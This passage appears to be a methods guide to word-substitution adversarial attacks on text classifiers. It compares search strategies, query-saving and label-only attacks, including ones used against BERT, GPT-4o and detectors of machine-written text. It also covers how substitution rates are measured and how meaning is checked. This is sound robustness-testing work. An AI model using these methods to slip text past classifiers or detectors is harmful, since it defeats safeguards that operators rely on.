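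A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and combines them. In the version by Singh and colleagues, each member is a list of replacements, starting with up to five chosen at random. The program favours members that bring the classifier closer to a wrong answer. It then combines pairs of them, giving each replacement a 50% chance of passing to the new text. If one version of the film review has "movie" and "excellent" and another has "simple", the new text might have "excellent" and "simple". Finally, the program picks another word at random and gives it the replacement that brings the classifier closest to a wrong answer.

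Particle swarm optimisation also works with a population of altered texts. In each round, it changes every text slightly and copies in words from that text's best version so far and from the best version in the whole population so far.

Yoo and colleagues ran these methods with identical candidates and constraints. The next table shows their results for BERT with WordNet candidates on Yelp business reviews, which are long, and on single-sentence film reviews. The attacks checked how similar each altered text was to the original and could change each word only once. The "masking" method ranks words by the effect of replacing them with an unknown-word marker. Query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the shares of words changed cover only reviews on which every method succeeded.

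| Method | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Yelp: words changed | Film: success | Film: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, best synonym | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% | 53.4% | 24 |
| Ranking by masking | 55.3% | 232 | 9.0% | 55.6% | 40 |
| PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% | 58.2% | 71 |
| Greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, eight versions | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% | 65.8% | 303 |
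| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% | 65.4% | 2,078 |

Replacing words in a random order succeeded on 53.9% of the Yelp reviews, only four points below PWWS, but changed almost twice as many words. This fits the 2019 results. Order mattered more when the candidates came from HowNet, which supplies longer lists. With those candidates, a random order succeeded on 72.3% of the Yelp reviews and PWWS on 95.1%.

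In the table, full greedy search succeeded slightly more often than PWWS on the film sentences, with about the same number of queries. PWWS used more queries than greedy search in eight of the 15 combinations of classifier, texts and candidates, and its success rate across all 15 was 2.5% lower on average. Yoo and colleagues question whether PWWS is worth using. Its remaining advantage is on long texts, where it needs far fewer queries than greedy search and changes fewer words than the rankings that need even fewer queries.

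The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. The particle swarm beat beam search by 1.2% on average but needed about six times as many queries, even with one extreme case excluded.

Morris and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with TextFooler's search, which ranks words by the effect of deleting them, on 1,000 film reviews. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, the genetic algorithm fooled BERT on 95.0% of reviews and the ranked search on 91.1%. The genetic algorithm averaged 3,226 queries, compared with 77 for the ranked search. Stricter constraints on meaning and grammar reduced the success rates to 12.0% and 10.6%, with query counts of 4,432 and 27. The choice of constraints changed the success rate by about 80 points, compared with less than four for the choice of search method.

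Constraints also matter for newer genetic attacks. Singh and colleagues' program, which has no constraint on meaning or part of speech, cut the accuracy of a CNN on film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8% but changed 21.4% of the words. BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT, cut accuracy to 27.6% and changed 12.9% of the words. Singh and colleagues recommend their program for security tests in which exposing every weakness matters more than keeping the text realistic.

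### Methods that save queries

Queries cost money when the classifier is a paid service, and they take time when it is a large language model. Sending many similar texts can also alert the operator of a real system. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 therefore focuses on finding the important words with fewer queries.

The usual ranking deletes each word in turn, so it needs one query per word. Belde and colleagues describe a method called BinarySelect, which deletes half the text at a time. For the film review, it would delete the first eight words, then the last eight, and continue with the half whose absence lowers the probability more. It would reach a single word after four rounds and eight queries, while the usual ranking needs 16 queries. But "recommend" and "great" are in different halves of the review, so deleting either half leaves some praise behind, and the method may continue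 with the wrong half.

Their own method divides the text only until the remaining segment is shorter than a tenth of the original, then tests each word in it. On IMDB reviews with WordNet synonyms, a version that first splits the text into sentences needed 362 queries to fool DistilBERT, compared with 425 for ordinary ranking and 484 for BinarySelect. Its success rate was 98%, one point below ordinary ranking, and it changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. The reduction in queries varied by classifier. Dividing the text without regard to sentences reduced the count from 593 to 475 for GPT-2, but only from 430 to 427 for Llama 3, the newest of the six models. PWWS used 1,498 queries against DistilBERT on the same reviews but changed only 5% of the words.

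Division saves more queries when the tester limits the number of replacements, but it then misses more of the important words. With a limit of three words per review, BinarySelect used 32 queries per success and ordinary ranking used 215, but they fooled DistilBERT on only 13% and 18% of reviews, respectively. With a limit of 15 words, the success rates were 37% and 56%. With no limit, both methods succeeded almost every time, because an attack that overlooks an important word early can still replace it later.

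Another way to save queries is to test replacements in advance. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, attacked film reviews containing the 200 most frequent suitable words in IMDB and recorded which replacements changed the label. They scored each replacement by its effect on the classifier's confidence, its estimated local importance, how often it had worked before, and how much it changed the meaning. The attack on a new review applies the highest-scoring replacements first. It needed 27 queries on average to fool BERT and succeeded on 99.7% of reviews. In the same test, TextFooler used 107 queries, PWWS 1,439 and a particle swarm attack 104,624.

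The figure of 27 excludes the queries used to prepare the dictionary, so the method saves queries only for a tester with many texts to attack. A dictionary prepared on a similar classifier worked almost as well, with 30 queries and 99.3% success. However, the best replacements for a word differed between BERT and older types of network. They also differed by the direction of the attack. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" helped turn positive reviews negative, but the reverse change was less useful on negative ones. Enhos and colleagues tested the method only on two-way sentiment classification.

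Many commercial services return only a label. PWWS can't rank words in that case, because most single replacements leave the label unchanged and so look equally useless. Attacks designed for this situation often begin by replacing words at random until the label changes, then try to repair the text while keeping the wrong label.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) improves the repair stage. Its program picks one of the changed positions at random, tries a different synonym there, and estimates whether the new version is worth a query. The estimate combines the quality of the text with the number of times changes at that position have so far accompanied a wrong label. The program sometimes accepts a version that looks worse, and it can return to a position it has already changed, which a greedy search can't do. But it never tries replacing words that the random start left alone, so an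 unlucky start can still exclude a better solution.

With 400 queries per IMDB review, LBA changed 4.2% of the words when attacking BERT, while the next-best label-only attack changed 14.1%. The label-only attacks all had the same success rate, 87.3%, because they shared a random starting point. TextFooler succeeded on only 40.3% of reviews with the same query budget, although it had access to BERT's output probabilities. On short film reviews, with 50 queries each, LBA fooled GPT-4o on 71.7% of reviews and changed 19.8% of the words. The next-best attack changed 31.8%.

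*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the unaltered text and looks for a small group of words that is enough to keep the label unchanged. It tests each group by keeping those words intact, changing other words at random and counting how often the label stays the same. In a phrase about "one great character interaction", keeping "great" was not quite enough, but keeping "great" and "character" together was. The program treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, spending its queries on the groups whose ranking is still uncertain. It then replaces the words in the chosen group. With 100 queries per text, Liang and colleagues report a better balance between attack success and words changed than seven earlier label-only attacks.

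This approach can fail when a text repeats its message. In the film review, either "great" or "recommend" might be enough on its own to keep the label positive, in which case replacing only "great" would not change it. Liang and colleagues' program then moves on to the next-ranked words if it has queries left.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

Random selection is the right choice for a fixed-rate set. Texts from PWWS would not give a fair comparison of several classifiers, because PWWS tailors each text to defeat one of those classifiers.

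For a test of deliberate evasion, Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search on texts of a sentence or two and a ranked search on anything longer than a few sentences. The film review is short enough for beam search, and even the eight-version beam search averaged only about 300 queries on similar texts. For long reviews, ranking by masking or deletion needs the fewest queries of the well-tested options. PWWS is worth its extra queries if the tester wants to change few words or compare the results with the many earlier studies that used it. Particle swarms make sense only when the tester wants to find as many failures as possible in a small sample of texts.

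If the classifier returns only a label, the tester needs a label-only method such as LBA, even if queries are cheap. Developers testing their own classifier can usually use its probabilities. Leaving these out of the test would make the classifier look safer than it is against an attacker who finds another way to estimate them.

Whichever search the tester uses, they should report the maximum number of queries per text and whether the average covers all texts or only successful attacks. An average over successes alone leaves out the queries used on texts where the attack failed. Belde and colleagues' ordinary ranking, with a limit of three words, averaged 215 queries over its successes and 238 over all reviews.

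## Setting and measuring the substitution rate

After choosing a rule for selecting words, the tester decides how many to replace in each text. Papers usually state this as a percentage, but the same percentage can mean very different amounts of change. A rate of 20% may mean a fifth of all words or a fifth of the eligible ones. Some programs treat the rate as a target and others as a maximum. A program may also count every word it tried to replace, including those with no synonym in the thesaurus.

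### Shares of all words and of eligible words

If the program replaces k words in a text of N words, E of which are eligible, the substitution rate is k/N as a share of all words and k/E as a share of eligible words. In the film review, replacing "film", "easy", "great" and "recommend" changes 25% of all words (4 of 16) and 50% of eligible words (4 of 8).

Small differences in how words are counted give different substitution rates for the same four replacements. NLTK's standard tokeniser treats the semicolon and the full stop as separate tokens. A program that uses part-of-speech tags to identify replaceable words, without a stopword list, also counts both uses of "is" as replaceable verbs.

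| What the program counts | Number in the film review | Rate with four replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation marks | 18 | 22% |
| All words | 16 | 25% |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, including "is" | 10 | 40% |
| Eligible words | 8 | 50% |

The substitution rate over all words equals the rate over eligible words multiplied by the share of words that are eligible: k/N = (k/E) × (E/N), where k is the number of substituted words, E the number of eligible words and N the total. The eligible share differs from text to text, so no single conversion works for a whole collection. It also caps the rate over all words, so a film review with only half its words eligible can't exceed 50%.

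*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* defines the rate as the percentage of eligible words replaced. Its program replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and leaves function words and punctuation unchanged. A rate of 100% in that study would therefore leave about half of the film review as it was.

The unit can also be something other than a word. Ming and colleagues counted only the medical terms they had selected. One of their example sentences has 17 words, including the term "colorectal cancer". If that is the only selected term, replacing it changes 100% of the selected terms but only two of the 17 words, or 12%.

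Another option is to limit substitutions to a fixed number of words. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a study of hidden marks in machine-written text, replaces up to five words per text with WordNet synonyms. Five words would be 31% of the film review but only 1.5% of a 325-word review. A fixed limit therefore suits texts of similar length, but in a mixed collection it makes the test much harsher on short texts.

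For a fixed-rate set, the share of eligible words is the better target, because every text with an eligible word can reach any rate from 0% to 100%, apart from rounding. But the number of replacements at a given rate depends on the thesaurus. If the tester adds a second source of synonyms and the number of eligible words in the film review rises from eight to twelve, a rate of 50% means six replacements instead of four. The report should also give the share of all words replaced, so that readers can compare the set with those built from other thesauruses.

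### Words and model tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one may be split into several, so replacing a word with a synonym can change the token count. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) therefore separates substitutions that keep the count the same from those that reduce or increase it.

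Counting words rather than tokens keeps the substitution rate independent of a model's vocabulary. Suppose a model stores "recommend" as one token but splits "commend" into two. Replacing "recommend" with "commend" changes one word of the film review but also adds a token. If the rate were based on tokens, the same altered text could have different rates for two classifiers.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and test programs commonly cut off the rest of a longer text. Replacements after the cut have no effect on the classifier's answer, so the substitution rate in the remaining text may differ from the rate in the full text. To avoid this, the tester can shorten the source texts before replacing words, leaving some room for synonyms that take more tokens.

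### RAID's synonym attack at 50%

A widely used benchmark shows how far a stated rate can be from the actual one. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, built a collection of more than six million texts for testing detectors of machine-written text. Eleven kinds of attack produced most of these texts, and none of the attacks queried a detector. For the synonym attack, Dugan and colleagues first planned to use an existing program, but found its synonyms poor and easy to spot. Their replacement works as follows:

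1. The program hides each token in turn and asks BERT for the 20 likeliest words to fill the gap. To save time, BERT sees only the 20 tokens on either side.
2. It rejects candidates whose part of speech differs from the original's.
3. It compares the word vectors of the original and each candidate, and rejects any candidate with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
4. It puts the remaining swaps from the whole text into one list and makes the θ × L swaps that BERT considers most likely. L is the length of the text in tokens, and θ is the attack rate, set at 50%.

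The procedure favours places where a different word would fit the context well, so its texts may read more naturally than texts with random replacements at the same rate. Its texts are also less representative of all the changes that the candidate lists allow.

The paper gives two definitions of θ. The formula in step 4 defines it as a share of all tokens, but the caption to the table of attack rates describes it as the fraction of available attacks that the program carried out. Suppose each of the eight eligible words in the film review has one valid swap. If punctuation is not counted, the formula requires eight swaps, which would change every eligible word, while the caption's definition requires only four.

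Shill and Nandi measured this attack on 2,160 texts and reported that it replaced a median of 21% of words. The caption's definition would give this figure if about 42% of words had a valid swap. The formula could also give it if the program ran out of valid swaps before reaching half the text, or if it chose several swaps for the same word. The 21% therefore doesn't show which definition the program followed. In either case, a reader who took the setting to mean that half the words had changed would overestimate the change by more than a factor of two.

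Shill and Nandi made the same measurement for other RAID attacks. The next table compares their figures with the settings Dugan and colleagues chose after reviewing altered texts by hand.

| RAID attack | Setting | Word positions that differ from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 50% | 20.9% |
| Switching the case of a word's first letter | 5% | 4.7% |
| Changing American to British spelling | 100% | 0.7% |
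| Adding common misspellings | 20% | 1.0% |
| Changing digits in numbers | 50% | 1.1% |
| Deleting "a", "an" and "the" | 50% | 81.6% |

The spelling attack changes every word it can but alters less than 1% of the text, because few words have a separate British spelling. The setting for switching case is close to the measured figure because it applies to all tokens, and nearly every word has a first letter to switch. The measured figure for deleting articles is too high because removing a word moves every later word up one place, and a program that compares the texts position by position counts all of them as changed.

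### Targets and ceilings

The tester chooses the substitution rate of a fixed-rate set in advance, but the rate of a search-based attack results from the search. PWWS, for example, changed less than 4% of the words in IMDB reviews but over a third in one test on Yahoo questions.

The tester can limit a search with a ceiling. The documentation of TextAttack lists a maximum share of changed words among the constraints of two published attacks, one based on a genetic algorithm and the other on a particle swarm. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, define the ceiling formally. An altered text x′ is allowed if each of its words is either the original or a listed synonym, and if

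Σᵢ 1[x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ] ≤ R.

The sum adds 1 for each position where the two texts have different words, and R is the maximum number of words the attacker may change.

The ceiling strongly affects how many versions an attack can choose from. The film review has eight eligible words with four candidates each, which gives 390,625 possible versions, counting the original. A limit of two changed words allows 481 of these, and a limit of four allows 21,985.

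Ye and colleagues wanted to prove that no permitted substitution could change a classifier's answer. In their tests, they set R equal to the length of the text, so the attacker could replace every word that had a synonym. *S-GBT* (2026) also aims at such proofs and allows a synonym at every position. A proof with no ceiling on the substitution rate also covers every lower rate, but a failed search under a 10% ceiling gives no assurance about 20%.

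A procedure that doesn't query the classifier can also limit the substitution rate. Khalid, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on AI-Generated Text Detection Models*, set the maximum share of changed words at 5%, or about 7.5 words in their average text of about 150. The program changed no more than eight words in a text and usually fewer, partly because its word vectors didn't cover every word. The percentages in their experiments with WordNet synonyms, which go up to 20%, are also maximums. A "20%" result from their paper may therefore involve far fewer changes than a set with exactly 20% of the words replaced.

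For some searches, a single run can provide results for many ceilings. PWWS and greedy search never undo a replacement, so if either first changes the classifier's answer after three replacements, it would have succeeded under any ceiling of three or more words and failed under a lower one. The tester can run the attack with a high ceiling, record the number of replacements at the first wrong answer, and work out the results for lower ceilings afterwards. This doesn't work for a genetic algorithm, because a lower ceiling might have changed its earlier choices.

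### Building a nested series of rates

Testing a single rate can give a misleading comparison. *WeaveMark* (2026), a study of hidden messages in machine-written text, tested synonym substitution at 10%, 20% and 30%. Its method beat all competitors at 10% and 20%, but at 30% one competitor recovered more messages from the longer texts. Testing several rates, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of eligible words, can show such reversals.

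If the program draws new words for each rate, it may replace "great" in the 10% version of the film review and leave it unchanged in the 20% version. A difference between the two results could then come from the choice of words as well as their number. A nested series avoids this by keeping every replacement from the lower rates when it moves to a higher one. For each text, the program does the following:

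1. It lists the eligible words, treating repeated words as separate items.
2. It draws one replacement for each eligible word and saves it.
3. It puts the eligible words in a random order and saves that order.
4. For each rate, it calculates the number of replacements, k, and replaces the first k words in the saved order.

Suppose the random order for the film review begins with "film", "easy", "great" and "recommend", and the saved replacements are "movie", "simple", "excellent" and "commend". With one replacement, only "film" changes. With two, "easy" also becomes "simple". With four, the text is "I highly commend this movie; the acting is excellent and the plot is simple to follow."

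The order is the same at every rate, so an unlucky order affects the whole series. The tester should repeat the process with several orders, as with a single random set. A program that decides separately for each word can also produce nested sets if it gives each word a random number between 0 and 1, keeps that number for the whole series, and replaces the word when the number is below the rate. RAID's ranking would give a nested series without random numbers, since the top 10% of a ranked list is always part of the top 20%.

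Random draws need a seed, a starting value that lets a program repeat the same sequence. If the whole collection shares one seed, removing a text can change the draws for every text after it. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking* avoids this by deriving each text's seed from the number of the image the text belongs to. A tester can similarly derive each seed from the text's identification number.

The program must also put each candidate list in a fixed order before drawing from it. Python programmers often remove duplicates by converting a list to a set, whose order can change between runs even with the same seed. Saving the chosen replacements preserves the attack set if the order or the software later changes.

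### Rounding and text length

Short texts can match a target rate only roughly, because one changed word is 6% of the film review and 0.3% of a 325-word review. The next table applies the four rates to the film review and to a 325-word review with 150 eligible words, rounding to the nearest whole number and halves up.

| Target share of eligible words | Film review: exact number | Film review: words replaced | Share of all 16 words | Long review: words replaced | Share of all 325 words |
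|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 8 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1 | 6.3% | 15 | 4.6% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2 | 12.5% | 30 | 9.2% |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 25.0% | 75 | 23.1% |

At 5%, the film review doesn't change, and neither does any other text with fewer than ten eligible words. A classifier tested only on such texts would appear perfectly robust. Always rounding up would give the film review one replacement at both 5% and 10%, so the two versions would be identical and both would exceed their targets.

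Random rounding keeps the average rate correct. The program draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each text and replaces ⌊rE + u⌋ words, where r is the target rate, E is the number of eligible words, and the brackets mean rounding down. The film review has eight eligible words, so at 5% rE is 0.4, and the program replaces one word if u is at least 0.6 and none otherwise. Over many such texts, 40% would have one replacement and 60% none, which averages 0.4. The series stays nested as long as the program uses the same u for a text at every rate.

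Random rounding suits large collections. With a few dozen short texts, it is simpler to set the number of replacements directly, such as one, two and four words, and report the resulting percentages. Rounding also affects ceilings on short texts. A 5% ceiling on all words allows 0.8 of a word in the film review. If the program rounds down, the attack can't change anything, so its failure isn't evidence that the classifier is robust.

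### Recording the realised rate

The realised rate, the share of words that the program actually replaced, is often lower than the intended rate. The most common reason is that the program chooses words before checking whether they have synonyms. Suppose a text has 100 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and the thesaurus has synonyms for 60 of them. A program that picks 50 of the 100 at random and skips those without synonyms will make about 30 replacements. The program can avoid this shortfall by picking only from the 60 words that have synonyms.

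Later checks on meaning may also reject some replacements. If the tester restores the original words, the realised rate falls, and the tester should record the lower rate. The recorded rate can also be too low. A program that replaces "film" with a simple find-and-replace command changes every occurrence in the text, including the first four letters of "filming", but records only one replacement.

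The program should therefore log each change as it makes it. The software for *RAID* returns the altered text with the number of edits and their positions. For a word-substitution test, the log should also include each original word, its replacement, and the values of N, E and k for that text.

Without a log, the tester has to compare the two versions. Comparing them position by position works only if every replacement is a single word. Deleting the first "the" from the film review removes one word in 16, but all 11 positions from that point on differ, which would give a rate of 69%. An alignment program first matches the words the two versions share, so it would find the single deletion.

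The average substitution rate can be correct even when some texts didn't change. In Shill and Nandi's sample, 47% of the texts had nothing for the RAID attack on digits to alter, and 34% had nothing for the spelling attack to alter. The synonym attack changed every text.

The average substitution rate also depends on how it is calculated. Replacing four words in the 16-word film review and four in a 325-word review gives rates of 25% and 1.2%, which average 13.1%. Dividing the total number of replacements by the total number of words gives only 2.3%. The average of the separate rates is usually more informative, because each text also counts once toward accuracy. For search-based attacks, the tester should state whether the average includes failures. A failed PWWS attack has replaced every word it could, so averaging only the successes leaves out the most heavily altered texts.

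### What to report

Another team can reproduce the rate if the report includes:

- the denominator, and how the program counts punctuation, hyphenated words and contractions;
- the rules for eligible words, the thesaurus version, the part-of-speech tagger and the stopword list;
- whether the percentage is an exact target, a probability for each word or a ceiling;
- how the program orders the words, rounds the number of replacements and treats words without candidates;
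- how it sets the seed for each text, and how many random orders the tester used;
- the saved orders and replacements, or the altered texts with a log of every change;
- the median and range of the realised rate, as a share of all words and of eligible words, and the number of texts that didn't change;
- for a search-based attack, the ceiling and whether the average rate covers all texts or only successful attacks.

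## Checking that meaning and label survive

The substitution rate doesn't show whether the altered film review is still favourable or still makes sense. The tester scores the classifier against the original text's label, so if a replacement changes the correct label, a classifier that predicts the new label is marked wrong.

### Five requirements

Morris and colleagues describe four kinds of constraint, which require an altered text to keep the source's meaning, add no grammatical errors, overlap with the source and not look altered. A classifier test also requires the correct label to stay the same, and keeping the meaning does not guarantee this.

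In the earlier example of a classifier that dates English, changing "why" to "wherefore" gives a reader good reason to assign the passage to the older period, so the classifier is right to change its answer. The same can happen whenever the label depends on style, as in grading how hard a text is to read.

A text can also keep its label when a substitution changes its meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes et al., 2021) includes a review that calls a film one of the "dullest" the writer has seen. The attack TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the remark. Human raters still gave the altered review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was scathing.

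The next table applies the five requirements to single replacements in the film review.

| Replacement | Keeps the meaning | Grammatical | Words unchanged | Looks unaltered | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "film" → "movie" | yes | yes | 15 of 16 | yes | positive |
| "recommend" → "commend" | yes | yes | 15 of 16 | doubtful | positive |
| "recommend" → "recommends" | yes | no | 15 of 16 | no | positive |
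| "great" → "large" | no | yes | 15 of 16 | no | positive |
| "easy" → "hard" | no | yes | 15 of 16 | yes | probably positive |

All five versions overlap equally with the source, so a tester can't use overlap to tell the good replacements from the bad ones. A tester who checked only the labels would probably accept all five.

Whether a valid example must also look unaltered depends on who will read it. Morris and colleagues cite the case of people who download an illegally shared document. These readers may know that somebody altered the text to get it past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can understand it.

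### Questions for human judges

To judge whether the meaning has survived, a person has to see the source and the altered text together. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, has a ready-made form for this, which asks how similar two sentences are. Morris and colleagues found that this wording favours synonym attacks, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. By that standard, a review that calls the plot "hard to follow" would count as very similar to one that calls it "easy to follow".

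They instead asked people to rate their agreement that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed a minimum average of 4 for an acceptable text. Each person saw the two passages side by side in random order, with the differing characters highlighted.

A person judging the label should see only one text, without the source's label or the classifier's answer. Somebody who has just read the source will remember whether it was favourable, so the source and its altered version should go to different people. Each batch should also include unaltered texts, both to keep people from assuming that every text is suspect and to measure how often they label unaltered texts correctly. In one test by Ren and colleagues, people put 58.0% of altered news stories in the right category, only 5.9 points below their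 score of 63.9% on unaltered stories.

Some annotators answer carelessly or misunderstand the task. After their study, Morris and colleagues recommended mixing in easy questions with known answers and rejecting work from anyone who does badly on them. For *Adversarial GLUE*, a collection of attacked texts for several language tasks, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a training round. Each annotator labelled 20 unaltered examples, saw the right answer after each one, and had to get at least 85% right to continue.

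Several people should judge each text, because individual judgments vary a lot. Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings per pair, and on average only about five of the ten people chose the same point on the scale. For labels, the usual measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e the rate expected by chance. If two people give the same label to 85% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Cohen's kappa compares two judges, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups.

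Wang and colleagues had five people label each text and kept the text only if at least four agreed. On short film reviews altered by TextFooler, Fleiss's kappa was 0.20 before this selection and 0.49 afterwards. Part of the rise is automatic, because they removed the texts that people disagreed about. A tester should therefore report agreement on the whole sample, before removing any texts.

Checking whether a text looks altered requires another test. Morris and colleagues mixed real film-review sentences with sentences altered by TextFooler and asked people which were which. People were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 57% of the altered sentences but also flagged 19% of the real ones. The sentences averaged only 20 words. Longer texts take more time to judge and usually contain more replacements that readers could notice.

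### What people found in published attacks

For their survey on meaning, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and text collection. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 out of 5 and those from the genetic-algorithm attack averaged 2.70, both well below the bar of 4. TextFooler's average is close to "not sure", but an average like this can include both harmless and absurd replacements. In one of its texts, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable".

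The human ratings that Ren and colleagues collected for their own attack, PWWS, look much better. They mixed 100 unaltered texts with 100 altered versions in each of three groups. Six people labelled the texts and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified each one. The table gives each figure before and after the attack.

| Texts and classifier attacked | Human accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Rated likelihood of machine changes |
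|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, word-level CNN | 98.0% → 93.0% | 99.0% → 22.0% | 1.80 → 2.50 |
| IMDB reviews, two-way LSTM | 93.0% → 88.0% | 86.0% → 12.0% | 1.70 → 2.08 |
| AG News stories, character-level CNN | 63.9% → 58.0% | 81.0% → 69.0% | 2.62 → 2.89 |

On the film reviews, the classifiers lost far more accuracy than people did, so most of the classifiers' errors there were real. A five-point drop on 100 texts could be partly chance, but human accuracy fell by five or six points in all three groups, which suggests the attack changed some labels or made them harder to recognise.

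These ratings are much weaker evidence about meaning, because nobody compared the altered texts with their sources. PWWS changed so few words in the long IMDB reviews that readers could label them correctly even if every replacement was poor. High human accuracy is therefore compatible with Chiang and Lee's finding that most of PWWS's replacements in news stories had the wrong sense.

The results for TextFooler show the same gap between label and meaning. Mozes and colleagues asked people to rate the sentiment of IMDB reviews that had fooled a RoBERTa classifier, and 93% of TextFooler's reviews kept the right sentiment. But its IMDB reviews averaged 3.41 out of 5 for preserved meaning in Morris and colleagues' survey. The two studies attacked different classifiers, but the difference fits the example of the "neatest" film. People could still recognise a bad review even though its wording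 no longer meant the same thing.

Mozes and colleagues also tested whether people could write better substitutions than software. They gave 43 participants film reviews to edit one word at a time, with instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar. The participants saw the classifier's answer after every change and could see which words influenced it most. They fooled the classifier on 49% of 170 reviews. Other people judged that 58% of the reviews that fooled it had kept their sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four automated attacks.

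This is likely because the easiest way to change a sentiment classifier's output is to change the sentiment, and the participants had a strong incentive to do so. The result also suggests that even fluent speakers have difficulty finding a harmless word that fools a good classifier. Among reviews that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, raters found no clear difference in naturalness between the human and automated edits. Naturalness tended to fall as the share of replaced words rose, with a correlation of −0.31. The sentiment figures exclude 80 texts whose average rating was exactly at the midpoint of the scale, which are among the texts whose labels were most in doubt.

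In the abstract of *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues give a much harsher estimate, that around 90% of examples are invalid or ambiguous, but their detailed results don't support it. Before anyone judged the texts, a program removed between 60% and 80% of the examples. It removed those that didn't fool every one of the three models used to build the collection, along with word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. A text that fools one model and not another can still be valid, so many of these removals aren't evidence of poor quality.

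Five people judged each remaining example. About 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four judges agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% failed because the agreed label differed from the original. If both ranges refer to all the judged examples, people rejected between 50% and 70% of them. That is a serious failure rate, especially since the program had already removed the most heavily altered texts. The rate covers attacks that use misspellings or restructure whole sentences, as well as synonym attacks.

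### What automatic filters miss

People can't read every altered text in a large attack set, so most attacks rely on automatic filters. Chiang and Lee tested the three common types on news stories from AG News.

One filter compares the word vectors of the original and the replacement, and rejects pairs whose similarity is below a threshold. This works only if good replacements score higher than bad ones. Suppose the similarities to "recommend" were 0.80 for "urge", 0.70 for "commend" and 0.60 for "advocate". A threshold of 0.65 would accept "commend", the only synonym with the right sense in the film review, but it would also accept "urge". Any threshold high enough to reject "urge" would also reject "commend".

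Chiang and Lee used counter-fitted vectors and measured this problem with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of accepted words that are matched-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of matched-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually admits more words that are not matched-sense synonyms. The AUPR summarises precision over all levels of recall. In this test, a perfect filter would score 1.0 and random guessing would score 0.5.

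| Matched-sense synonyms compared with | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms from another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter removes antonyms and unrelated words well, but it barely separates "commend" from "urge", the distinction that matters most to a tester who draws candidates from WordNet. It scores below chance on word forms because a form such as "recommends" tends to be closer to the original word than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore removes good synonyms and keeps ungrammatical word forms.

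Sentence encoders are supposed to take context into account. An encoder turns a passage into one list of numbers, and the filter compares the lists for the source and the altered text. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per story with words of a single type, such as antonyms, and used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to compare each altered story with its source. Similarity scores for antonyms were close to those for synonyms, and synonyms with the right sense scored no higher than those with the wrong one. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity usually stayed above about 0.80. Many attacks use a threshold of 0.85 or lower, so some of these random replacements would pass the filter.

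These encoders do reasonably well on standard tests of sentence similarity. For instance, the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on one widely used benchmark. But most encoders have not been trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which is the only kind of pair a substitution test produces. Comparing the whole text instead of a few words around each replacement makes the differences even harder to detect, because the unchanged words raise the similarity score further.

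Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which the free checker LanguageTool found no errors, and changed the verbs by a rule that always made the sentence ungrammatical. They altered an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool detected an average of only 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues used the same checker when they found that TextFooler had added errors to 50% of its texts and the genetic attack to 32%, so the true shares may well be higher.

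A grammar checker can help if the tester compares each altered text with its source, because informal reviews already contain many errors. In a study by Mozes and colleagues, LanguageTool found an average of 10.8 errors per review before any changes, 11.7 after TextFooler's changes and 15.0 after BAE's. BAE increased the number of errors in 92% of reviews.

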